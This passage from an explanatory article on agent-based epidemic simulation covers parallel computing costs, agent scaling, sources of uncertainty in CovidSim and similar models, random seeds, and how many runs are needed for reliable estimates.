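Loimos avoids this work by keeping separate lists of the susceptible and infectious people at each place and comparing only people on different lists. In an office with 10 infectious and 990 susceptible workers, that leaves 9,900 pairs out of 499,500. Kitson and colleagues later found that the program was still processing the arrivals and departures of susceptible people at places with no infectious visitors. Skipping those places made a simulation of Michigan 1.67 times faster on 128 cores. The computing time for each simulated day then followed the epidemic, peaking when infections were rising fastest. In a program like this, a run takes less computing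 time if a lockdown works than if it fails.

### Splitting a population across processors

A single run can use many cores if each handles a share of the population, but the cores must exchange data because people in one share can infect people in another. Suppose one core handles Oakland and another handles San Francisco. When an infectious woman from Oakland goes to work in San Francisco, the second core needs her data before it can calculate whom she infects there. If an uninfected commuter from Oakland catches the virus at work, the first core needs that result before it simulates the commuter's return home.

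In Loimos, some parts of the program store data about people and others store data about places. Every simulated day, the parts for people send each person's health state to the parts for the places that person visits. Those parts calculate who was exposed and send the exposures back, and the program then determines who has become infected. Each stage can start only after all the messages from the previous stage have arrived.

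CityCOVID transfers the simulated people themselves between processors. Ozik and colleagues identify three things that slow the simulation: packing and unpacking each agent's data, sending it, and having more agents on some processors than on others. To reduce packing and unpacking, each processor keeps a copy of the fixed attributes of every agent who has ever visited it, so only the changing attributes have to travel. To send less data and spread the agents more evenly, the team treated Chicago as a network of 1.2 million places linked by 1.9 million trips and divided it into parts with similar numbers of visitors and as little travel as possible between them.

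Dividing work unevenly between cores slows a run because the other cores must wait for the slowest one. If one of 128 cores has twice the average load, each simulated day takes twice as long as it should, and the other 127 cores are idle for about half of that time. In Loimos, Kitson and colleagues sorted places by state, county and neighbourhood, cut the list into pieces with equal numbers of visits, and put people in the same pieces as their homes. For Michigan, this alone made the program 5.6 times faster on 128 cores and 3.6 times faster on 4,096.

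The original version also sent every visit from the people to the places every day, although most schedules never changed. Storing the schedules with the places more than halved the remaining run time on 128 cores. All the improvements together made the program 31 times faster on 128 cores but only 6 times faster on 4,096.

### Waiting time and total computing

Wall-clock time is how long the user waits for a result. Total computing, measured in core-hours, is the number of cores multiplied by the wall-clock time in hours, and it determines how many runs fit within a fixed computing allowance. Splitting a run across more cores usually shortens the wait but increases total computing.

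The two Loimos runs in the table show that adding cores shortens a run but increases the total core time. With 32 times as many cores, the California run time fell from about 4 minutes to 42 seconds, a factor of 5.8, while the total rose from 8.6 to 48 core-hours. Core time per interaction rose from about 0.16 microseconds on 128 cores to 0.90 on 4,096, largely because of communication and waiting. Small populations gain even less from extra cores. For Arkansas, with 2.7 million people, each simulated day took roughly as long on 1,024 cores as on 256.

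The two simulations of the United States are a more extreme case. EpiSimdemics finished in about 10 seconds, while EpiCast took at least 8 hours, nearly 3,000 times as long or more. Their total computing use was almost equal, at about 1,900 core-hours for EpiSimdemics and at least 2,000 for EpiCast. EpiSimdemics was fast mainly because it ran on 655,360 cores.

A team that needs many runs should therefore split each run across as few cores as memory and the deadline allow. On 4,096 cores, 32 runs of California would take 22 minutes if they ran one at a time on all the cores, but only 4 minutes if they all ran at once on 128 cores each. Covasim's users mostly do this, giving each run a single core.

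Confusing CPU-hours with wall-clock time can make agent-based models look less practical than they are. Murgai and colleagues compare a CityCOVID run, which they put at 100 CPU-hours, with the 20 to 35 seconds needed by their emulator, a fast approximation trained on the output of a slow simulation. They call this a ten-thousandfold reduction in wall-clock time. But CityCOVID finishes in about 6 minutes on 256 cores, which is only 10 to 18 times as long as the emulator takes. Murgai and colleagues also say the speed of the 42-second California run is unattainable outside supercomputing centres. That is fair for 42 seconds, but the 4-minute version needs only 128 cores, which fit in one server with two processors.

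### Graphics processors

A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different data. This suits part of an epidemic model, since calculating the probability of infection takes the same few multiplications for every edge. A program that stores its agents in arrays also needs less restructuring to run on a GPU than one built from objects.

Contact networks are harder to simulate efficiently on a GPU. A GPU is fastest when neighbouring cores read neighbouring entries in memory, but a person's contacts can be stored anywhere in the arrays. Several cores may also record an infection for the same person at the same moment, and the program has to determine which one to keep. An early GPU simulation from 2010 largely avoided the problem by replacing the contact network with a version of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid interacts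 only with the cells around it.

Most of the large simulators that Kitson and colleagues surveyed don't use GPUs, and neither does Loimos. Ozik and colleagues thought moving the disease calculations to GPUs might speed up CityCOVID, but expected logging to be difficult because thousands of cores would have to record changes in health at once. Newer simulators can be designed for GPUs from the start. ExaEpi, the simulator that Murgai and colleagues used to train their emulator, is built on AMReX, a software library that runs on both CPUs and GPUs.

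### Letting one agent stand for many people

The easiest way to shorten a run is to simulate fewer agents and count each one several times. With a scaling factor of 10, a city of 2 million becomes 200,000 agents, and the modeller multiplies every result by 10. This treats the city as ten districts of 200,000 people with identical epidemics. The run takes about a tenth of the computation.

The price is extra randomness. Every count becomes a multiple of the scaling factor, so at one agent per 100 people a county can have no deaths or 100 deaths, but never 5. The effect on the spread of results is easy to calculate if deaths are independent of each other. When the expected number of deaths is m, chance alone gives a standard deviation of √m. With f people per agent, the model expects m/f agents to die, with a standard deviation of √(m/f), and then multiplies the result by f:

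```
standard deviation with scaling = f × √(m/f) = √(f × m)
```

For 400 expected deaths, the standard deviation is 20 in a full-scale model, 63 with 10 people per agent and 200 with 100 people per agent. Real epidemics vary more than this because infections come in chains, and having each agent represent more people also makes the chains more erratic. An outbreak that begins with 100 infectious people will almost never die out by chance, but a single infectious agent representing all 100 could easily infect nobody.

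Averaging many scaled-down runs removes the extra noise from the mean, but 100 runs at one-hundredth scale take as much computing as one run at full scale. The spread between the scaled-down runs would still exaggerate how much chance matters in the real city.

Covasim's solution is dynamic rescaling, which uses one agent per person while infections are rare and increases the factor as the epidemic grows. Its developers give the example of 100,000 agents in a city of 1 million. The program rescales by a factor of 2 whenever 10% of the agents are no longer susceptible. At first the agents represent only 100,000 of the city's residents. When 10,000 of them have been infected, the program keeps 5,000 infected agents, each now counting as two people, and raises the number of susceptible agents from 90,000 to 95,000, who now represent 190,000 people. Repeating the step gives this sequence:

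| Total infections so far | People per agent after rescaling | People represented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 200,000 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 400,000 |
| 40,000 | 8 | 800,000 |
| 80,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

The number of agents stays at 100,000, so the computation per simulated day doesn't grow. The simulation also keeps the natural randomness of the early outbreak, when single infections matter most.

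Some distortion remains because, just before the first rescaling, 90% of the agents are susceptible, while in the full city the share would be 99%. The simulated virus therefore spreads about 9% more slowly at that moment than it should. Covasim's default settings rescale earlier and in smaller steps, at 5% and by a factor of 1.2, which roughly halves the early error. Rare events late in the epidemic are still represented coarsely, because by then each death in the model counts as ten.

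### The Netherlands at three resolutions

Hesam and colleagues tested how much accuracy a simulation loses when each agent represents more than one person. They simulated the first COVID-19 wave in the Netherlands with one agent per 100 people, one per 10 and one per person, and compared the average of the runs with actual hospital admissions. Going from 1:100 to 1:10 reduced the error by 49.3%. Going from 1:10 to full scale, with ten times as many agents, reduced it by only another 1.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

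The 1:100 runs also varied much more, and their admissions showed signs of a double peak, although the real wave had only one peak. A forecaster using that version might have warned of a second surge caused only by the scaling. The team suggest using coarse versions to narrow down the model's unknown parameters with less computing before moving to full scale.

These results are for national admissions, which reached several hundred a day. Scaling distorts local results more. In Eindhoven, Groningen and The Hague, daily admissions stayed below about 15. At 1:10, one admitted agent would represent 10 admissions, which is most of a city's busiest day. At 1:100, it would represent 100, several times the busiest day's total.

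For those three cities, the team tested the quality of the population data rather than the number of agents. Replacing a randomly generated population with government records of each resident's age, sex, work, education and municipality reduced the error by an average of 36%. The random population was a weak baseline because it assigned people to municipalities at random, regardless of how many people lived in each.

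An earlier version of this model took 20 hours to run with one agent per person, on hardware its developers did not specify. Hesam and colleagues rebuilt it on BioDynaMo, a simulation platform designed for biomedical research, and a run at that scale now takes less than 5 minutes on one 192-core machine.

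## Why a single run is not a forecast

Even a program that can simulate the whole Netherlands in five minutes produces only one of the many epidemics its model allows in each run. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, the figures in *Report 9* came from one simulation, while later reruns averaged the results of ten. Using one run instead of ten hardly matters for some of those figures, but a single run is close to useless for others, such as the date an outbreak reaches a particular town.

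### Four sources of uncertainty

A prediction from an agent-based model can be wrong because of chance, unknown parameter values, the model's structure, or the assumed scenario. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) used the last three categories to examine the Imperial College model and tested chance separately.

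| Source | Example from CovidSim | How modellers can study it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Different people catch the virus first | Replicates with different seeds |
| Parameters | People might become infectious 3 days after infection, or 6 | Runs with different parameter values |
| Model structure | The program doesn't explicitly model care homes | Comparison with models built differently |
| Scenario | The government might close schools sooner | Separate results for each scenario |

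Replicates measure only the variation that chance causes between runs, not the error from wrong parameter values. If a team uses an R0 of 2.4 and the true value is 3.5, a thousand replicates will give precise results for an epidemic that spreads more slowly than the real one.

When a team varies both seeds and parameters, the two kinds of spread combine as follows:

```
total variance = average variance among replicates
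               + variance between the averages for different parameter values
```

Suppose two transmission probabilities are equally plausible. One gives an average of 400 hospital admissions next week and the other gives 600, and repeated runs with either value have a standard deviation of 30. The total variance is 30² + 100² = 10,900, so the standard deviation is about 104, but a team that tried only one value would report 30.

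### The chance that an outbreak dies out

Chance matters most when few people are infected. Suppose one infected traveller arrives in a town where nobody is immune, and each case infects 2.5 others on average. Let q be the probability that the chain of infections ends by itself. If the traveller infects k people, each of them starts a separate chain, and all k chains must end, which has probability qᵏ. Averaging over the possible values of k gives:

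```
q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …
```

Here pₖ is the probability that a case infects exactly k people. If everyone is equally infectious and only luck determines how many people each case infects, k follows a Poisson distribution. With R as the average number of secondary cases, the sum becomes:

```
q = e^(−R(1 − q))
```

The easiest way to solve this is to start with q = 0 and keep putting the result back into the right-hand side. With R = 2.5, the first result is 0.082, which is the chance that the traveller infects nobody. The next results are 0.101 and 0.106, and the sequence settles at 0.107, so the outbreak dies out about 11% of the time.

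People also differ in how long they stay infectious. If they recover at a constant rate, as the SEIR equations assume, some recover almost at once and others remain infectious for weeks. The number of secondary cases then follows a geometric distribution, and the sum has an exact solution:

```
q = 1 / (1 + R(1 − q))
(1 − q)(1 − Rq) = 0
q = 1/R = 0.40
```

(The other solution, q = 1, applies only when R is 1 or less.) The average case still infects 2.5 people, but 29% of cases now infect nobody, compared with 8% under the Poisson distribution, so the outbreak is nearly four times as likely to die out.

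If n travellers arrive and start independent chains, the outbreak goes extinct only if every chain ends, so the probability of extinction is qⁿ. *Stochastic effects on the dynamics of an epidemic due to population subdivision* (2020) applies the same rule to several initial cases in an SIR model. The table adds a third distribution, a negative binomial with a dispersion parameter of 0.1, to represent superspreading, in which a few people cause most infections.

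| Secondary cases (average 2.5) | Cases that infect nobody | Extinction, 1 introduction | 3 introductions | 10 introductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 8% | 11% | 0.1% | under one in a billion |
| Geometric | 29% | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| Negative binomial | 72% | 86% | 64% | 22% |

### When the wave arrives

Ten introductions make an epidemic almost certain in the first two rows of the table, but they don't fix its date. One run may have several unlucky early cases and grow quickly, while another has a single chain of infections that barely survives for two weeks. Once hundreds of people are infected, both runs grow at the same rate, so the second stays behind. *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models* (2023) shows that in an SIR model this early randomness persists as a random shift in the date of the peak. The ordinary SIR equations reproduce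 the shape of the wave well but give only one date for it.

In the geometric case, among outbreaks that start from one introduction and survive, the number of infections on a given day of early growth follows an exponential distribution. The largest 5% of these outbreaks are at least 58 times the size of the smallest 5%. Growing 58-fold takes 5.9 doublings, so with a doubling time of three days, the shift between the two groups is at least 18 days. If ten introductions arrive on the same day and all survive, the shift shrinks to about 5 days. With a doubling time of two weeks, the shifts are 82 and 21 days. In practice, the arrival dates are also unknown, which adds further uncertainty.

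Modellers can sometimes find this spread without thousands of runs. *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions* (2023) treats the epidemic as random only until it reaches a certain number of cases, then uses deterministic equations to project it to the peak. For an SIR model, this takes a fraction of the computing time of full simulation.

### National totals and local outbreaks

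In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), Rice, Wynne and colleagues measured how much CovidSim's results vary by chance. They reran the mitigation scenarios of *Report 9* for the whole United Kingdom, with about 70 million simulated people, and averaged ten runs of each. Total deaths and demand for intensive care beds varied by around 5% between runs, and the date of the peak by around five days.

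That 5% is small, but it is far above the roughly 0.2% we would expect if deaths were independent in scenarios with at least 200,000 deaths. They are not independent, because one chance event early on can affect thousands of later deaths.

Local results were far less certain. Rice and colleagues found that different towns had outbreaks in different runs, and that the timing of an outbreak in a given town was uncertain by months. The model could reliably predict that local spikes would occur somewhere. Counts of rare outcomes are also uncertain, at any scale. If the expected number of deaths among children is four, the standard deviation is two, or half the expected number, even when the deaths are independent of each other.

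Chance also matters more when each case infects about one other person, because chains of infection are then always close to dying out. Fadikar, Stevens and colleagues illustrated this in *Staying on Track* (2025) with 2,000 agents moving at random on a grid. With a 6.8% chance of transmission per contact, the epidemic died out with some random seeds and grew with others. At 25%, the epidemic curves for different seeds were much more alike.

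In *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*, Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022) argue that forecasters greatly underestimate the role of chance. They modelled epidemics as a branching process and derived equations for how its variance changes over time. In one example with two waves, the second wave was smaller on average but more uncertain, because the number of people infected after the first wave varied between simulated epidemics. The example had no superspreading and no uncertainty about the parameters.

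Penn and colleagues also simulated the early UK epidemic from 31 January to 16 March 2020, with an R0 between 2 and 4. When they included chance as well as parameter uncertainty, the epidemic could have had more than four times as many deaths. This is a much larger difference than the 5% that Rice and colleagues found, but the two groups asked different questions. Penn and colleagues started with the first weeks of the outbreak and assumed that the number of deaths was unknown. The CovidSim runs covered the whole epidemic, and total deaths over two years depend little on whether the wave comes a week early. *Report 9* had also matched its model to early deaths, which removes much of the uncertainty about how far the epidemic has progressed.

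A forecaster with good data on an established epidemic is therefore in a better position than Penn and colleagues' example suggests, but chance still adds uncertainty. When they forecast the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong from day 60, after it had peaked, including chance made the uncertainty 1.3 times as large as parameter uncertainty alone.

### Why the average can resemble none of the runs

If an outbreak dies out in 40% of runs and infects 10,000 people in the other 60%, the average is 6,000 infections, a total that occurs in none of the runs. Averaging epidemic curves can mislead in the same way, even when every run has a large epidemic.

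Suppose two runs produce bell-shaped waves that differ only in timing, each with a standard deviation of 10 days and a peak of 1,000 hospital admissions a day. One peaks on day 50 and the other on day 70. On day 60, both runs have 607 admissions, which is also the peak of their average. The average wave is lower and wider than either run, though the total number of admissions is the same. If the region's hospitals can admit 700 patients a day, admissions exceed that limit for about 17 days in each run but never in the average. If the peaks were 60 days apart, the average would have two waves, each peaking at 500 admissions a day, although each run has only one wave.

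Percentiles plotted around the average can still understate the peak if modellers calculate them separately for each day. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary island of a million people whose scientists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. The scientists simulate the same epidemic with different starting dates and summarise the results day by day. The islanders use the summary to prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, but every simulated epidemic peaks above 4,000.

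Juul and colleagues found the same effect in real projections of Danish hospital admissions from the spring of 2020. By definition, a quarter of the curves are above the 75th percentile on any given day. But in a set of 500 curves that assumed Danes would stop social distancing, 67% of the peaks were above the 75th percentile for the day they occurred. The curves came from a deterministic compartmental model run with different parameters, so this problem affects any set of curves that peak at different times.

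One remedy is to rank entire curves. Juul and colleagues repeatedly drew a random group of curves and gave a point to every curve that stayed between the group's highest and lowest values at every time point. They then plotted the area covered by the half of the curves with the most points. A simpler remedy is to count how many runs produce a given event, which is more useful for hospital planning than an average curve. If half the runs have at least 300 admissions a day for 20 days in a row, and all runs are equally likely, the model gives that event a 50% probability.

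The average of many runs can also match the data well when individual runs do not. Fadikar and colleagues plotted results from CityCOVID, the Chicago model, for ten sets of parameter values with 30 replicates each. The averages matched actual deaths and hospital admissions well, but many of the replicates did not. The team therefore searches for random seeds, as well as parameter values, that reproduce the data.

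### The uncertainty study of CovidSim

Edeling and colleagues studied CovidSim for a Royal Society programme that supported pandemic modelling. They counted every entry in the input files and found 940 parameters. Many of these, such as the vaccination settings, had no effect on COVID-19 simulations at the time. With advice from the Imperial team, they chose 60 parameters to vary in exploratory tests and kept the 19 that noticeably affected the results.

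They gave each of the 19 parameters a range and treated every value within it as equally likely. For example, the latent period (the time between infection and becoming infectious) ranged from 3 to 6 days, and the delay before sick people isolated ranged from half a day to 3.5 days. Trying just three values of each parameter in every combination would have taken 3¹⁹ runs, or about 1.2 billion. The team instead used an adaptive method that starts with one value for each parameter. At each step, it compares new runs with the predictions of a formula fitted to the earlier runs, then adds values for the parameters where the formula was furthest off. This reduced the number of runs to 3,000 for each scenario.

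Both scenarios combined case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing, and school and university closures. Distancing and closures switched on and off depending on the weekly number of new intensive care cases.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that start the measures | 60 | 400 |
| Weekly intensive care cases below which they stop | 15 | 300 |
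| Average relative spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average relative spread of predicted deaths | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Amplification | 3.13 | 1.99 |

In scenario 1, inputs with a relative spread (standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 20% produced predictions of deaths with a relative spread of about 60%. Stricter control led to fewer deaths but a larger relative spread, because a few parameter combinations allowed the epidemic to escape control.

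*Report 9* gave 8,700 deaths for scenario 1, and a newer version of the code gave 9,500. The mean across the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and the highest plausible totals were five or six times the figure in *Report 9*. Part of the gap probably comes from the ranges tested. The default delay before isolation was one day, but the middle of its range was two days, so people in a typical run isolated later than *Report 9* had assumed. The range for household compliance worked in the other direction, since the default of 50% was the lowest value tested.

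Three parameters accounted for about half the variance in deaths in scenario 1 and two-thirds in scenario 2. The latent period mattered most for a brief time at the start. After that, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before isolation mattered most, and both depend on how people behave.

Even with all this spread, the predictions did not match the UK's recorded deaths. Scenario 1 clearly predicted too few. Scenario 2, which used the *Report 9* settings that gave the highest mortality, came closer but still did not match them. In both scenarios, the simulated epidemic grew too slowly at the start, which suggested that the real one had begun earlier than *Report 9* assumed. A third set of 3,000 runs, with thresholds estimated from actual intensive care admissions, gave similar results.

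Rice and colleagues showed that CovidSim's match to the recorded deaths depended heavily on the scenario settings. The match was good with an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5, although they acknowledge that changing other settings could also have produced a fit. Edeling and colleagues had fixed R0 in each scenario, so they could not explore this range in any of their runs. They also point to the model's structure, because CovidSim didn't explicitly represent hospitals and care homes, where COVID-19 spread widely.

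Edeling and colleagues stress that *Report 9* never claimed its settings would match the deaths of the following months, so the mismatch does not make it a failed forecast. In a separate article, Edeling and Crommelin write that their results are "not an argument against modelling" but a reason to publish error bars. A single prediction might put demand for intensive care safely below capacity even when the same model gives a substantial probability that demand will exceed it.

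The study measured the effect of chance in a much smaller experiment. CovidSim uses four random seeds, two to create the population's network and two to control how infection spreads. The team varied only these seeds in 81 runs of scenario 1, and deaths varied much less than when they had changed the parameters. They therefore kept the seeds fixed in the main study, so its 3,000 runs include no replicates. They warn that chance could matter much more for a disease with few cases.

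### What a fixed seed guarantees

A fixed seed repeats a run exactly only if the program uses the random numbers in the same order. Repeating a run helps programmers find bugs, because they can change one part of the code and check that nothing else has changed.

Programs that run several threads at once on different processor cores can lose this order. In May 2020, tomgreen66 reported such a problem in CovidSim in *The codebase is deterministic* (2020), a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub. When the program assigned people to schools and workplaces, several threads could draw from the residents of the same area. The result depended on which thread drew first, so the same seed could create slightly different networks.

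A CovidSim developer replied that every such network was an equally valid random outcome, and that runs which loaded a saved network repeated exactly. Using many threads also cut the work from hours to minutes. tomgreen66 remained unconvinced, because threads that interfered with each other might slightly bias the assignments. Public criticism of the code continued. Later that month the developers restricted this step to one thread, which did not significantly change the results.

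According to the instructions for *CovidSim*, the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis' model, a run is guaranteed to repeat exactly only with the same seeds and the same number of threads. Each thread has its own random number generator, so a run on 16 threads differs from a run on 8. Edeling and colleagues exactly reproduced the results of the original, unreleased version on Microsoft's Azure cloud service but not on a Linux machine.

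Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, independently checked the public version, and CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. His results were identical to Ferguson's from the same code, and mostly within 5% of the figures in *Report 9*. Imperial College London attributed the remaining differences to the change that made the code deterministic, slightly different population data, and the use of ten runs instead of one. Eglen did not review the epidemiology, as the University of Cambridge noted, so his check did not test whether inputs such as R0 were correct.

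Using the same seed also doesn't make two policies directly comparable. Suppose a team runs a model with and without a school closure, using the same seed. The runs are identical until the closure begins. The program with the closure then stops drawing random numbers for contacts at school, so the number that would have determined whether a pupil caught the virus now determines whether a shop worker does. From that day on, the two runs differ almost as much as two replicates with different seeds.

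If a school closure reduces deaths by 2% and chance gives each run a standard deviation of 5%, then comparing one run with the closure to one run without it will show the closure increasing deaths about 39% of the time. Modelers can reduce this error by averaging over many runs of each policy. They can also rewrite the program to give each agent a separate stream of random numbers, so that a change at one school doesn't alter the random numbers used for people with no connection to it.

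## How many runs are enough

The number of runs a team needs depends on what it wants to estimate. Estimating a rough average may take only a few dozen runs, but estimating the chance of a rare event or a small difference between two policies can take hundreds or thousands. A thousand small Covasim runs take less than half an hour on a laptop, while a thousand CityCOVID runs would take at least 13,000 core-hours.

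### The error of an average

Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of s, and each run has its own seed, so the results are independent. The variances of independent results add up, so the sum of n runs has a variance of n × s². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

```
variance of the average = n × s² / n² = s² / n
standard error          = s / √n
```

The standard error is the typical distance between the average of n runs and the average the team would get from unlimited runs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models* (2021) calls this the Monte Carlo error and recommends running the model until it is negligible, then reporting the number of runs.

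If single runs vary by 20%, 100 runs give a standard error of 20% / √100, or 2%. Halving it to 1% takes 400 runs. The average of many runs falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true average about 95% of the time, so a team that can tolerate an error of d needs about this many runs:

```
n = (1.96 × s / d)²
```

With s at 20%, an error of at most 10% takes 16 runs, 5% takes 62, and 1% takes 1,537.

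The standard error measures how precisely the runs estimate the model's average, not how uncertain the forecast is. After 400 runs the team knows that average to within about 2%, but single runs still vary by 20%. Because the real epidemic happens only once, a forecast of the average plus or minus 2% would be far too confident.

### Quantiles

Forecasters usually describe that spread with quantiles. The 97.5% quantile of next week's hospital admissions, for example, is the number that admissions have a 97.5% chance of staying below. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many teams every week, asked for quantiles from 1% to 99%.

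Few runs land in the tails. Out of 50 runs, a team can expect 1.25 above the 97.5% quantile and 0.5 below the 1% quantile. There is a 28% chance (0.975⁵⁰) that all 50 runs fall below the 97.5% quantile, and a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none falls below the 1% quantile. In either case, the team has to guess the tail from the shape of the rest of the distribution.

The approximate standard error of the quantile at probability p is:

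```
√(p × (1 − p) / n) / f
```

Here f is the probability density at the quantile, which measures how closely the runs cluster there. In the tails the runs are far apart, so f is small and one extra run on either side moves the estimate a lot. The errors in the table are percentages of the mean, assuming normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean.

| Quantity | Standard error with 100 runs | Runs needed for a standard error of 2% |
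|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0% | 100 |
| Median | 2.5% | 157 |
| 95% quantile | 4.2% | 447 |
| 97.5% quantile | 5.3% | 714 |
| 99% quantile | 7.5% | 1,394 |

Epidemic totals often have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, in which case the high quantiles take even more runs.

### Events that may never appear

If an event has probability p in each run, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is:

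```
P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If an event has probability p in each run, a team needs about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is 300 runs for a 1% event. If hosp
itals stay within capacity in all 50 runs of a simulation, the probability that they are overwhelmed could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

Gaudou, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *COMOKIT*, tested how many runs were enough for a model of Son Loi, a Vietnamese commune of about 10,600 people. They simulated an uncontrolled epidemic 500 times and compared the first 25, 50, 100 and 250 runs with the full set. The median curves had the same shape in every set. But three of the 500 runs produced little or no epidemic, and none of those three was among the first 100.

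The team chose 50 runs for their policy comparisons, partly to keep extreme outcomes in the sample. But if such outcomes occur at a rate of three in 500, a set of 50 runs has a 74% chance of containing none. Even 500 runs give only a rough estimate of the rate, since three extreme outcomes in 500 runs are consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%. Estimating the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take more than 16,000 runs.

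### More parameter sets or more replicates

These calculations assume fixed parameter values. A team that doesn't know the right values must divide its runs between trying more parameter sets and repeating the ones it has already tried. The law of total variance, which the previous section used to combine the two kinds of uncertainty, also shows how to divide the runs. Let W be the average variance among replicates and B the variance between the averages for different parameter sets. If the team draws m sets at random from the plausible range and runs each one r times, the overall average has this variance:

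```
B / m  +  W / (m × r)
```

Replicates reduce only the part due to chance, W / (m × r). A run with a new parameter set reduces that part equally, because m × r is the total number of runs, and also reduces B / m. The best way to estimate the overall average is therefore to run every parameter set once, each with a different seed.

Suppose a team has enough computing time for 100 runs to forecast hospital admissions. Repeated runs with the same parameters have a standard deviation of 30 admissions, and the averages for different parameter sets have a standard deviation of 100.

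| Parameter sets | Replicates of each | Standard error of the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 50 | 2 | 14 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |

If the two standard deviations were swapped, 100 single runs would still be best, but by a small margin, with a standard error of 10 admissions compared with 14 for ten sets of ten runs.

Running each parameter set once can't show how much of the spread comes from chance, so the team needs to run some sets at least twice. With 50 sets run twice each, the average variance within the pairs estimates W, the variance due to chance. The variance between the 50 pair averages estimates B + W/2, where B is the variance due to parameter uncertainty, because averaging two runs halves the chance variance. If the variance is 900 within pairs and 10,450 between pair averages, then B is 10,450 − 450, or 10,000. Parameter uncertainty would then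 account for 92% of the total variance, B + W, and better data on the parameters would help much more than extra replicates.

Running each parameter set many times is worth the computing time when chance can produce different kinds of outcome. *Calibrating a Stochastic Agent Based Model Using Quantile-based Emulation* (2017) reports 100 runs of an epidemic model for each of 100 parameter sets. For some sets, all the curves stayed close to their average. For others, the curves split into two groups, with the epidemic stopping before week 20 in some runs and growing throughout the year in others. One or two runs per set could not have shown which sets behaved this way.

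### Comparing two policies

The effect of a policy is a difference between two simulated outcomes, X without the policy and Y with it. The variance of that difference is:

```
var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 × cov(X, Y)
```

The covariance, cov(X, Y), measures how much the two results rise and fall together. If the results are independent, the covariance is zero and their difference is noisier than either result alone. If both results have standard deviation s and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2s²(1 − ρ).

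In the earlier example, a school closure cuts deaths by 2%, but chance makes single runs vary by 5%. If the runs are independent, the difference between a run with the closure and one without it has a standard deviation of 7.1%, and reducing the standard error to 1% takes 50 pairs of runs. If the two runs in each pair have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 2.2% and five pairs are enough.

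Simulating both policies with the same parameter values raises the correlation between their results, since a more transmissible virus causes more deaths with or without the closure. Also using the same random seed usually raises it only slightly more, because once one run draws a random number that the other doesn't, the later numbers are used for different decisions in the two runs.

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solves this by tying each random number to a particular agent, decision and time step. The method is built into Starsim, a simulator that follows the design of Covasim.

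Each kind of decision, such as whether an agent gets infected or how long the incubation period lasts, has its own random number generator. The program calculates each generator's seed from the run's main seed and the name of the decision, so the two runs start with identical generators. At each time step, the program moves every generator to a position that depends only on the step number, regardless of how many random numbers the run has already used.

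The program then draws a list of numbers for each decision, and every agent takes the number at its own fixed place in the list, called a slot. If the agents in slots 0, 5 and 21 catch the virus on the same day, the program draws 22 numbers to determine how ill they become and uses three of them. This wastes 19 numbers, but the agent in slot 21 gets the same number even if a policy has protected the agent in slot 5.

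Transmission is harder because it involves two agents. If the program drew one random number for each contact in order, removing a contact would shift the numbers for all the contacts after it. Starsim instead draws a number for each agent and combines the two agents' numbers with a fixed formula, so closing a school does not change the random number for a shop worker and her customer.

Klein and colleagues compared this method with ordinary shared seeds. The table shows how many times more runs the shared seeds needed to reach the same standard error.

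| Simulation | Comparison | Ratio of runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic on a fixed network | Vaccinating 5% of people | over 10 |
| Epidemic on a fixed network | Vaccinating 90% of people | about 1.2 |
| HIV, infections averted by male circumcision | After 5 years | 24 |
| HIV, infections averted by male circumcision | After 20 years | 2.3 |
| HIV, infections averted by male circumcision | After 50 years | 1.4 |

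Matching random numbers saves the most runs when a policy has changed few lives so far. One prevented infection changes who is exposed next, so the epidemics with and without the policy gradually diverge. This divergence is a real consequence of the prevented infection, so matching can't remove it. It can even make a helpful policy look harmful in an occasional run. In the HIV example, a few matched pairs of runs had more infections with circumcision than without it, but this happened in far more of the pairs with ordinary shared seeds.

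Modellers of a whole country may not get the same savings. These two examples started with at most about 10,000 agents, and in the vaccination example the advantage shrank as the population grew. Existing programs may need substantial rewriting, and one of the methods for building matched contact networks becomes very slow with many agents. Matched numbers also make only the estimated difference between policies more precise, not the average for either policy.

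### A rule for stopping

A team rarely knows s in advance, so it has to estimate s from the runs themselves. The following procedure works for averages and for differences between policies:

1. Choose the quantities to report and the largest acceptable error, d, for each. When comparing policies, use the difference within each matched pair as the quantity.
2. Run 100 replicates and calculate the standard deviation, s, of each quantity.
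3. Stop if 1.96 × s / √n is no larger than d for every quantity.
4. Otherwise, use (1.96 × s / d)² to estimate the total needed, run another batch, and check again.

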